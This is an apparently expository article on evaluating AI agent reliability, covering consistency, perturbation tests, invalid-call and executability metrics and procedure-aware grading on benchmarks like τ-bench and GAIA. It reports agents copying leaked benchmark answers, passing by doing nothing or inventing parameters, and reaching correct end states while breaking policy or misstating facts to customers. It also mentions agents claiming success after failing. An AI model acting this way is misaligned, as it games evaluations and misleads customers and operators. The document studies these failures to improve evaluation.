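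The February 2026 version mistakenly scored every task with mixed results as 0, so a 4–1 split received the same score as a 3–2 split. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, explains the correction. The old scores are still informative because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks showed that the runs agreed on 20 tasks for an agent with 83.1% accuracy, but on only 8 for an agent with 65.4% accuracy.

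The two trajectory metrics compare which actions an agent takes across runs and the order in which it takes them. Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the booking, cancels and refunds, while another looks up the booking before the customer. The runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 on action types. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four steps, so they score 0.5 on action order. This difference is harmless, but if an agent sometimes refunds before it cancels, an interruption between the two steps could leave the customer with both the money and the ticket.

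The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.90. The score is capped at 1, even if accuracy improves.

For predictability, the agent states after each run how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. These reports can be well calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which runs to check.

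The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because, according to Rabanser and colleagues, averaging would hide rare but severe harm. They define risk as the chance of a violation times its average severity. If an agent breaks a rule in one task out of 100, and the violation deletes a company's database, the risk is only 0.01. Including the resulting safety score of 0.99 would raise the agent's overall average. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they are still working out how to measure safety. The current method uses the language model GPT-4o to find violations and rate their severity.

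### How much reliability has risen

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses the 26 airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants on web research, files and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers set the models' sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever they could, so the remaining variation came mostly from the computing systems running the models. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with simulated faults in 20% of calls, and with altered data formats and tool interfaces.

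Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over the period while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by the software company causaLens, reports yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability in the February version. Those figures predate the corrected consistency formula.

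In late November 2026, the tracker showed the same pattern across agents. The least accurate agent scored 16.7% on accuracy and 0.69 on reliability, and the most accurate scored 80.0% and 0.85. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker did not yet include Claude Opus 4.8 or newer models, so the finding may not hold for them.

The raw gains of 0.21 in accuracy and 0.03 in reliability exaggerate the difference, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 76% for accuracy and by about half for reliability, so reliability still improved less by this measure.

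Between the same two agents, consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97, while predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81. Nearly 80% of the gain in reliability therefore came from agents estimating their own success better and becoming much less overconfident.

Even the gain in predictability is partly a by-product of higher accuracy. The tracker measures overall predictability with the Brier score, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can score 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence after every run. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, since an agent with 80% accuracy can't score below 0.36, while one with 50% accuracy can score 0. The metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend, which makes the small rise in reliability more striking.

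Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 reported confidence that was even modestly useful for choosing which runs to trust.

Errors in a benchmark can also distort these measures. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers left out τ-bench's defective tasks, most agents looked better calibrated.

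Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also argue that average accuracy can't support a claim of reliability, and recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in all of k runs. They add that such a claim holds only for stated operating conditions. Five runs in an unchanged environment, for example, provide little evidence of what happens when a supplier renames a field.

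### Changing the environment

Perturbation tests deliberately change the conditions an agent works under. If an agent succeeds because of an accidental feature of its environment, such as the order of fields in a record, changing that feature should lower its score. An agent that understands the task should be able to adapt.

The Princeton tests on τ-bench changed a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and renamed the argument reservation_id to reservationId. The harness translated the agent's calls back before running them, so the tools worked as before. Of the 15 agents on the tracker, 11 kept at least 94% of their accuracy, averaged over τ-bench and GAIA. Simulated faults also did little damage. Rewording the instructions hurt more, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96. Several models lost much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request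 leads to a narrow set of valid calls however the customer phrases it, while a reworded research question can start a different search.

These changes are mild, since anyone who understands reservation_id will understand reservationId. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes the meaning from names altogether. Its simulated computer has 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections. In the scrambled condition, tools have names like fn_3d8a and their arguments have names like arg_0. The output labels are also obscured, and random codes replace the words for success and failure. The agent has to learn what each tool does by trying it.

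Each agent worked through 20 sequences of five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. An agent's completion rate is the share of sequences in which it solved all five tasks. In a harder condition, a quarter of the tool names changed places between tasks. The hardest condition added random timeouts on 15% of valid calls and a limit of ten actions for certain procedures.

| Model | Normal names | Scrambled names | Scrambled and moving | All changes |
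|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 15 models | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Six models had identical scores under normal conditions but differed greatly under others. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still had a 100% completion rate when names were scrambled, so they can work out unfamiliar tools by experiment. However, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%.

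The other models' earlier successes are still valid despite the drop. A name like read_file is a form of documentation, and using it is part of doing the job well. A human administrator would also struggle if every command had a random name. The drop shows that these models relied on names, which matters mainly if they will be used on badly documented systems.

Full completion also hid a change in method. Sonnet 5 needed about 26 actions per sequence with normal names and 116 with scrambled ones. When the scrambled names also moved between tools, it needed 194, although another strategy would have taken far fewer actions. Suppose fn_a used to read files but now tests the network. An agent that remembers fn_b used to test the network should try fn_b next, see what it does now, and repeat this until it finds the file reader. Toh and colleagues calculate that an agent that had already identified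 every tool would need about 4.25 extra actions per task on average. Sonnet 5's total rose by 78 actions over four changes, or about 19 per change.

Part of the excess arose because Sonnet 5 had not identified every tool before the names started to move. Toh and colleagues also found that the agents generally searched exhaustively instead of following the chain. With a budget of 100 actions per task, exhaustive search was enough for a perfect score.

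### Exploits that work every time

Repeated runs can show that a success was lucky, but they can't show whether consistent success comes from skill or from an exploit. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench, for example, has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Rewording the customer's request or renaming the tools wouldn't change its score, because it never reads the request or calls a tool.

The Princeton researchers report a similar problem on GAIA. The folder with each task's input, which the agent could access, also held a file containing the correct answer. Paths to attached files contained the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available on public websites. The researchers found many cases in which the agent went straight to one of these copies. They have since removed the answers from the files, hidden the benchmark's name and blocked the common sites that host copies.

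An agent that looked up every answer would have had a pass^k of 1 for every k. It would also have scored well on robustness, since rewording a question doesn't change its answer, and its high confidence would have been justified. Its safety score might also have been perfect, because the paper's GAIA rules cover personal data, false information and harmful code, and copying a correct answer breaks none of them.

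A perturbation can expose an exploit only if it disrupts what the exploit depends on and still lets an agent complete the task legitimately. Blocking the copied answers does this, because an agent that does its own research can still use the rest of the web, but renaming fields does not. The designer therefore needs some idea of the exploit before choosing a perturbation.

Alternatively, Pan and colleagues would define failure more broadly, to include policy violations and unauthorised actions even when the result is correct. If the benchmark forbids looking up answers, a run with a copied answer is then already marked as a failure when pass^k is calculated. This requires a grader that reads the trajectory, because the copied answer is identical to one the agent worked out itself.

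## Prefix executability and invalid tool calls

The simplest thing to look for in a trajectory is whether the tools accepted the agent's calls. An invalid call is one that can't run because of its format, its arguments or the current state of the environment. The usual measure is the invalid-call rate:

invalid-call rate = invalid calls / all calls

The six-call airline run has an invalid-call rate of 1/6, because the system rejected only the cancellation with the mistyped booking number. Computing this rate doesn't require an answer key. But two evaluators can get very different rates from the same trajectories if they define invalid calls differently or use different denominators.

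### Choices behind the rate

A call to the airline's tools can fail in four ways:

- Format: the agent leaves out a bracket, and the harness can't parse the call.
- Unknown tool: the agent calls a refund tool that isn't on its list.
- Bad argument: the agent leaves out the booking number or puts a name in its place.
- Unmet precondition: the call is well formed, but no booking has that number, or the booking is already cancelled.

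A program can find format errors, unknown tools and most bad arguments by comparing the call with the list of tools and their schemas, which are formal descriptions of the arguments each tool takes. It has to run or simulate the call to find an unmet precondition. The mistyped cancellation is a well-formed call for a booking that doesn't exist, so an evaluator who checks only schemas would give the six-call run an invalid-call rate of 0.

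Published definitions of invalid tool calls differ. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports one rate for calls to tools that don't exist and another for calls with malformed syntax or invalid arguments. *LiveClawBench* (2026) searches the tools' replies for error keywords and treats the result as a lower bound, since a call can be wrong without producing an error message. *IACM-RL* (2026) counts both calls to unavailable tools and repeated calls, and the same call can count twice, so the rate can exceed 1. If an agent calls a missing tool ten times with the same arguments, all ten calls count as unavailable and nine also count as repeats, which gives a rate of 1.9.

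The reported rate of invalid calls also depends on the denominator. If an agent makes one invalid call in a run of two calls and one in a run of 98, pooling all the calls gives a rate of 2%, while averaging the rates of the two runs gives 25.5%. The share of runs with at least one invalid call is 100%.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested 29 models in eight environments and classified runs, instead of calls, by how they ended. A run could end normally, exceed a limit on turns or context, or end because of invalid output. Invalid output had two categories: "invalid format", where the agent ignored the format instructions, and "invalid action", where it followed them but chose an action that wasn't allowed.

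Averaged over the models, 53.3% of runs in the database environment ended in an invalid format and none in an invalid action. In a simulated household, 64.1% ended in an invalid action and none in an invalid format. Liu and colleagues attribute the database figure to strict formatting rules and the household figure to models that made up actions outside the permitted set. The type of error therefore depended on the environment as much as on the model. Many runs that ended normally still failed the task. In the operating-system environment, 75.0% of runs ended normally, but even the best model, GPT-4, solved only 42.4% of the tasks.

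### Invalid calls and accuracy on PlanBench-XL

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as invalid if the harness can't parse it, if the argument names are wrong, or if the agent hasn't yet found the tool or obtained an input the tool needs. It pools the calls from all tasks and divides the number of invalid calls by the total.

The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see all the tools at once, so it has to search for them, and even the shortest solutions take five to nine calls. Some tools come with a warning that their output may be wrong. If an agent passes a value from one of these to another tool, the environment rejects the call, but the call counts toward a separate rate, not the invalid-call rate. In the paper's worked example, an agent makes six calls, of which one is invalid and one uses an unreliable value. Both rates are 1/6, and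 the agent still gives the right answer. An evaluator who counted every rejected call as invalid would report an invalid-call rate of 2/6.

The table shows eight of the ten models. The last column is the share of the kinds of information returned by the agent's calls that were relevant.

| Model | Accuracy | Invalid-call rate | Relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% | 91.5% |
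| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 21.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 3.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 6.1% | 35.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest invalid-call rate and the highest accuracy, but the other models didn't follow the same pattern. GPT-5.4 solved half the tasks while Qwen3-8B solved none, even though their invalid-call rates were almost the same. Qwen3-8B made roughly 20 calls per task, judging by its number of turns and its ratio of searches to calls. Nearly all of these calls were valid, but most of the kinds of information they returned were irrelevant.

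Across the ten models, the correlation between invalid-call rate and accuracy was −0.443, so the rate accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. With only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Accuracy correlated much more strongly (0.902) with the number of new kinds of information an agent's searches uncovered. Liu and colleagues conclude that reliable calling is necessary but doesn't by itself explain the differences in accuracy. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini support the first point, since an agent that wastes half its calls is unlikely to finish a long task.

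They also replaced some useful tools with broken ones. Some returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and some silently returned nonsense, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. The silent failures did the most damage in every model tested. A call to such a tool is valid in form and produces no error, so the invalid-call rate doesn't count the call where the run went wrong.

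### BFCL v3 and calls that should have waited

The multi-turn part of version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has four categories of 200 conversations each, and on some turns the agent should not call any tool. In the base and long-context categories, the agent has the information and tools it needs. In the missing-parameter category, the user leaves out a required detail, so the agent should ask for it. In the missing-function category, the benchmark withholds a tool for one turn, so the agent should say that it can't do the job. The missing detail or tool arrives on the next turn.

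BFCL's grader compares the environment state with a reference after each turn but skips turns where the reference has no calls. It therefore doesn't grade turns where the agent should have asked the user a question or refused, and a wrong call in such a turn affects the result only if it makes the state differ from the reference after a later graded turn.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, measured how often this hides a mistake. The model xLAM-2-70b, trained specially for tool calling, passed 74.5% of the missing-parameter conversations but asked a question in only 8.5% of them, so it passed at least 66% without asking. Some agents supplied invented values for the missing parameters, such as "my_token", which satisfies a schema because the tool expects text there.

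In the missing-function category, Zhao and colleagues audited 78 conversations in which the smaller xLAM-2-8b never refused, and found that it called the withheld tool in 92.3% of them. In one, the user wanted to buy shares while the order tool was unavailable. The agent placed the order with the correct arguments, then placed it again when the tool came back, which left a duplicate order. The simulator must have run the first call even though the tool wasn't on the agent's list. An evaluator would have counted that call as valid by searching for error messages, but as invalid by comparing it with the list.

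### Where the first error happens

The invalid-call rate also ignores the order of calls. An agent that fails only on its first call has the same rate as one that fails only on its last. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose measures based on where the first invalid call occurs. A prefix is the first k calls of a run, and it is executable if every call in it is valid.

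The scorer is a fixed program that doesn't use a language model. It replays the run from the starting state. For each call, it checks that the tool was available, the arguments fit, the agent had already obtained the information it used, and the preconditions held. It then checks that the environment accepts the call. Any valid sequence gets full credit, because the scorer doesn't compare the run with a reference solution.

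Let T be the number of calls in a run and F its first-error depth, the position of the first invalid call. If there is no invalid call, F is T + 1. The other measures follow from these two numbers and the final result:

- The executability curve gives, for each depth k, the share of all runs with F > k.
- The trajectory executability rate, q, is the share of runs with no invalid call.
- The normalised area is the average of (F − 1)/T, the fraction of each run completed before its first error.
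- The recovery rate, r, is the share of runs that succeed among those with an invalid call.

The curve can fall even when nothing goes wrong, because the denominator still includes runs that have ended. For example, two flawless runs of four and six calls give a curve of 1 up to depth four and 0.5 at depths five and six. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore define a second version that divides by the number of runs that reached each depth, which stays at 1 in this example.

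The table applies the measures to the six-call run and three variations on it.

| Run | Invalid-call rate | First-error depth | Normalised area | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six calls, with the third rejected | 1/6 | 3 | 2/6 | 1 |
| The agent gives up after the rejected call | 1/3 | 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| The agent adds six harmless lookups at the end | 1/12 | 3 | 2/12 | 1 |
| Four calls, none rejected | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

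The normalised area can be misleading. An agent that gives up after the rejected call scores 2/3, twice the score of one that corrects the number and completes the task. Extra lookups after the error halve both the area and the invalid-call rate, which makes the area worse but the invalid-call rate better. The trajectory executability rate avoids this problem because it records only whether any error occurred.

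### Successes with and without an error

Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to 564 tasks. They took 200 from BFCL v3, 50 from each category, and 200 from ToolSandbox, a benchmark with a simulated user and tools for jobs such as managing contacts. The other 164 were the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench. They ran three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) once on every task in each of four harnesses, for a total of 6,768 runs.

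In all four harnesses, an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The first harness has only this agent. The second adds a planner, which writes a plan that the agent may ignore. The third gives the agent the plan as an explicit instruction. The fourth also has a language model check the plan for missing tools, bad arguments and unmet preconditions before the agent acts, and the planner gets up to five attempts. The results below are for GPT-5.4.

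| Benchmark | Harness | Runs with no invalid call | Normalised area | Recovery rate | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | No plan | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| BFCL v3 | Optional plan | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| BFCL v3 | Unchecked plan | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| BFCL v3 | Checked plan | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| ToolSandbox | No plan | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
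| ToolSandbox | Optional plan | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| ToolSandbox | Unchecked plan | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| τ³-bench | No plan | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| τ³-bench | Optional plan | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| τ³-bench | Unchecked plan | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| τ³-bench | Checked plan | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

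On BFCL v3, agents with checked and unchecked plans both had a final success of 0.94, so ranking them by final score would miss the difference in invalid calls. Of the runs with a checked plan, 94% had no invalid call, compared with 47% of the runs with an unchecked plan.

Final success splits exactly into two parts:

success = qs + (1 − q)r

Here s is the success rate of runs with no invalid call. With an unchecked plan, 94 of the 200 BFCL runs had no invalid call, and the rounded figures imply that all 94 succeeded. Of the other 106, 93 succeeded. So q is 0.47, s is 1 and r is 0.877, and the overall success rate is 0.47 + 0.465 = 0.935. About half of the successes came after an invalid call. With Llama 4 Maverick in the same harness, only 10 of 200 runs had no invalid call, and 138 of the 148 successes (93%) came after one.

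On BFCL, GPT-5.4 recovered in 93 of 106 runs with an unchecked plan but in none of 61 without a plan. This difference is hard to explain. The errors were probably of different kinds, because their timing can hardly account for the whole difference. Errors came earlier with the unchecked plan, which left more time for repairs. The first call was invalid in 23% of those runs, compared with 5% of the runs without a plan. The recovery rate of 0.00 for checked plans is based on only 12 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 24%.

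On τ³-bench, 95% of GPT-5.4's runs without a plan had no invalid call, but only about 44% of those runs succeeded. The agent usually made calls that the airline and retail systems accepted, but it was much worse at choosing the right ones. Checking the plan brought no clear benefit. In a separate experiment that kept the initial plans fixed, the most thorough check raised the share of runs with no invalid call by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0), while adding about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that advance plans may become outdated as the customer responds. There was also little room for improvement, since so few runs contained an invalid call without a plan.

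These results reflect the particular harnesses more than GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model scored 51.6% on all 800 BFCL conversations and about 80% on the τ²-bench versions of the airline and retail tasks. Rezaeian and colleagues obtained much higher scores on BFCL with plans and much lower ones on τ³-bench. The comparison between checked and unchecked plans is more reliable because both harnesses ran the same tasks with the same model settings.

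### Executability as evidence of competence

An invalid call can be a sensible way to learn. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number as the contact's identifier. The system rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then searches for the number, finds the identifier and deletes the contact. Its first-error depth is 1, so its normalised area is 0, although it needed only one more call than an agent that searched first. On a badly documented system, such as the one with scrambled tool names in ScrambleToolBench, trial and error may be the only way to proceed.

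What the agent does after an error is often more informative than the error itself. *LiveClawBench* measures the share of errors after which the agent changes the arguments or switches to another tool, rather than repeating the call or giving up. The six-call run gets a full score because the agent corrected the booking number at once. Since this measure doesn't depend on the final result, it can credit a good response to an error even if the task was too hard for other reasons. But it also credits an agent that replaces one wrong number with another.

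Invalid calls aren't always the worst mistakes either. If the system had accepted the mistyped number as another passenger's booking, that passenger would have lost their flight, yet the six-call run would have had an invalid-call rate of 0 and perfect executability. A rejection often means that the environment's checks have prevented harm. The measures are most useful where even a failed attempt does some harm, such as using up one of a limited number of tries or sending the case to a member of staff.

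A harness can also remove invalid calls without making the model more capable. For example, it can prevent malformed arguments by restricting the model's output to text that fits a tool's schema. Rezaeian and colleagues didn't test this restriction, so their ranking of harnesses might change under it. Their scores also leave out errors that the plan checker catches, because they count only calls that reach the environment. That is the right choice for an operator who wants to know how the whole system will behave, but in a comparison of models it can make an error-prone model with a strict harness look better than a model that makes fewer errors without one.

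Calls that pass a schema filter can still be wrong in several ways. In *From State to Action*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that checks the agent's view of the task and its planned action before each call. They measure separately whether a call fits its schema, whether the agent made it too early, and whether its arguments are outdated or lack support in the conversation. In one example, a user picks a museum from a list, and the next tool needs the museum's identifier in the public database Wikidata, but ordinary agents pass it the museum's label from the list. In another comparison, all calls fitted their schemas with or without the stricter checks, but only the stricter checks eliminated outdated arguments.

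An agent can also avoid invalid calls by making few or no calls. Rezaeian and colleagues treat a run with no calls as a single action, which is valid only if the benchmark allows the task to be completed without tools. An agent can still reduce its risk by making only a few safe calls. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations with three requests each. GPT-5.4 Mini made the fewest calls, 3.6 per conversation, and had the highest efficiency score but the second-lowest task success, at 56.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on efficiency but succeeded on 69.6% of requests.

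The effect can be much larger on a benchmark that rewards inaction. Zhao and colleagues found that two models trained for tool calling, xLAM-2-8b and Hammer-2.1-7B, never changed the database in their τ²-bench runs. Both still passed 46% of the 50 airline tasks, namely the 7 where the agent should refuse and the 16 where the reference solution only looks up information. They passed 5.3% of the retail tasks, where most customers need something changed. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench had shown that such passes were possible, and these results confirm it with real models. An agent that never tries to change a record can't have such a change rejected, so measures of invalid calls would tend to make these models look safe despite their limited usefulness.

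These measures also offer little protection against exploitation, because exploits usually consist of valid calls. On GAIA, an agent that opened the file containing the correct answer used a tool it had been given and a path that existed. If it did nothing else, its invalid-call rate would be 0, and its normalised area and final success would both be 1. An honest agent that mistyped one file name while doing its own research would score worse on both measures of executability, even if it reached the same answer.

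## Procedure-aware evaluation and rule-breaking successes

The six-call run at the airline desk ended in the right state, but the agent never asked for the required confirmation. Neither τ-bench's reward nor the invalid-call rate reveals this fault. A grader can find it only by comparing the trajectory with the airline's policy.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this approach procedure-aware evaluation. They call a run that reaches the right end state by breaking a rule a "corrupt success". If the rule is part of the job, such a run is a false pass. It usually isn't exploitation, since skipping the confirmation did not raise the agent's score.

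### Four checks and a gate

Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading (looking up a booking), writing (cancelling it) and communicating (telling the customer about it). Communication needs its own checks because a customer who hears the wrong departure time is badly served even if the booking is right. Each of their four integrity checks compares two parts of the record:

- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the policy. The six-call run fails because the agent changed the booking without a confirmation.
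- Policy faithfulness compares the agent's statements about the rules with the rules themselves. An agent that invents a 48-hour window for free cancellation fails.
- Execution consistency compares the agent's claims about its actions with its tool calls. An agent that announces a refund it never issued fails.
- Data faithfulness compares the facts the agent reports with what the tools returned. An agent that misquotes a fare fails.

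A gate then combines the checks with the benchmark's own verdict:

gated success = success × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent × questions

The last two factors record whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it dealt with every direct question. Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single fault anywhere in the run turns a success into a failure.

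Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the policy, the task's expected answer and the full transcript, and had to name the turn where each fault occurred. The table gives the results before and after the gate.

| Domain | Model | Success | Gated success | Successes that failed a check | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
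|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The gate changed the ranking in one place. On the retail tasks, Mistral scored seven points higher than Kimi without the gate and eleven points lower than Kimi with it. GPT-5 ranked first in both domains either way.

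GPT-5's gated pass^4 is low more because it is inconsistent than because it can't do the tasks. At least one of its four runs succeeded and passed every check on 87% of the retail tasks, but all four did so on only 24%. Mistral had at least one such run on only 36% of the retail tasks.

Some of these successes would have done real harm. Mistral told one customer that an upgrade would cost $69, and after the customer agreed, the system took $209 from a gift card. The run passed because the customer did want the upgrade. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. That run passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

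### How strict the rules are

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher percentage, based on tests of a tool called AgentPex on 424 τ²-bench trajectories. A language model first turns the agent's instructions into lists of rules. For one airline task, it produced 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its steps. Language models then grade the trajectory against these lists. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

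Many of these violations were minor. Of the 723 that Sharma and colleagues counted, 449 were cases where Claude wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call. The airline's instructions forbid this, but it seldom affects the customer. In seven far more serious cases, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, which neither of the other two models did. Yet o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the rules about steps, while Claude scored 59.2, so a buyer who relied on that score would have chosen o4-mini.

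AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task and marks the agent down for departing from it, so some of its standards don't come from the company. In one example, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost marks because it didn't look them up again afterwards. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that one mistake can be penalized twice if the same instruction appears in two lists. They also ask which instructions an agent must obey and which are only advice. For example, Claude sometimes did sums itself, such as correctly adding $248 and $259, instead of calling the required calculator.

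In other settings, agents mostly break rules that few people would call minor. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission. Across all runs, 82% of permission failures concerned the patient's consent. The 28% rate is close to GPT-5's 27% on τ-bench, but the conduct behind the two figures is different.

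Checking rules with code makes the verdicts repeatable, but the rules themselves can still be wrong. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program to check tool calls on AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers plant instructions in the text that an agent reads. In 71 successful runs, the agent made a call that the program would have refused. In 26 of those runs, the user had asked for the change that the call made, so more than a third of the apparent violations came from rules that were stricter than the task.

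A policy can also leave the right answer open. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven τ²-bench airline tasks with this problem. τ³-bench's maintainers revised all seven by changing the customers' instructions or the expected actions, but they didn't change the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, one permitting a workaround and the other refusing it, so a judge that reads only the policy can get both right only by luck.

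Cao and colleagues' checks also penalize omissions. Kimi failed policy faithfulness because it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the policy allows a cabin upgrade. Claude Opus 4.5 used that exception in its workaround. An airline that disliked the workaround might have preferred Kimi's answer.

### How accurate the judge is

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 (95%). With 50 tasks, three models and four runs each, the success rates imply about 296 airline successes. The seven false alarms therefore came from about 172 successes that broke no rules, a rate of 4%. At that rate, an agent that solved every task without breaking a rule would still have a gated pass^4 of about 85%, so false alarms can't explain GPT-5's score of 18%.

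This reading covered only flagged runs, so it can't measure how many violations the judge missed, and the true share of rule-breaking successes could be higher. GPT-5's lead is also less certain because GPT-5 judged its own runs. The judge was about equally precise for all three models, but leniency towards its own runs would lead it to miss violations, which this reading couldn't detect.

Human readers make mistakes too. In the $69 upgrade case, Cao and colleagues also say that Mistral invented an original price of $131, because the records show a payment of $161. But the new fare was $340 and the system charged $209, which implies an original fare of $131. The agent's figure was probably right, and the other $30 may have paid for something else, such as insurance. The overcharge is still a violation, so the verdict on the run doesn't change.

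The simulated customer caused some of the faults. In four of Mistral's 14 failures of execution consistency, the run stopped before the agent could act. The same thing happened to GPT-5 with a customer who had a family emergency. The agent correctly refused to cancel or change her ticket, then offered a new booking, which the policy allows. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message. The run earned full marks only because the booking never went through, since any change to the database would have counted as a failure.

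*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides evidence about missed violations. Two people labelled 120 of 2,160 τ²-bench runs without seeing any automatic verdict. Even after meeting to align their criteria, they agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of the runs (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They had settled on a lenient definition, under which a run complies if its final state does, so the six-call run would probably count as compliant.

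No automatic evaluator agreed well with the final labels. Four of them, including a judge with the policy document, matched the labels on policy compliance in an estimated 60% to 67% of runs, while calling every run compliant would have matched 69%. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11 labelled runs in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, and the strongest judge passed six of them. When given the policy document, the strongest judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. Cao and colleagues' judge had the expected answer as well as the policy, so these error rates may not apply to it.

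A simple program in Im's study also caught all 11 runs by flagging any database change in a task that required none. This is unsurprising, because a run counted among the 11 only if it contained such a change. The program would not flag the six-call run, where the changes were expected and only the confirmation was missing.

### Claiming success after failing

An agent can also fail the task and say it succeeded. This doesn't raise its score on a final-state check, but it misleads the customer and any operator who relies on the agent's own reports.

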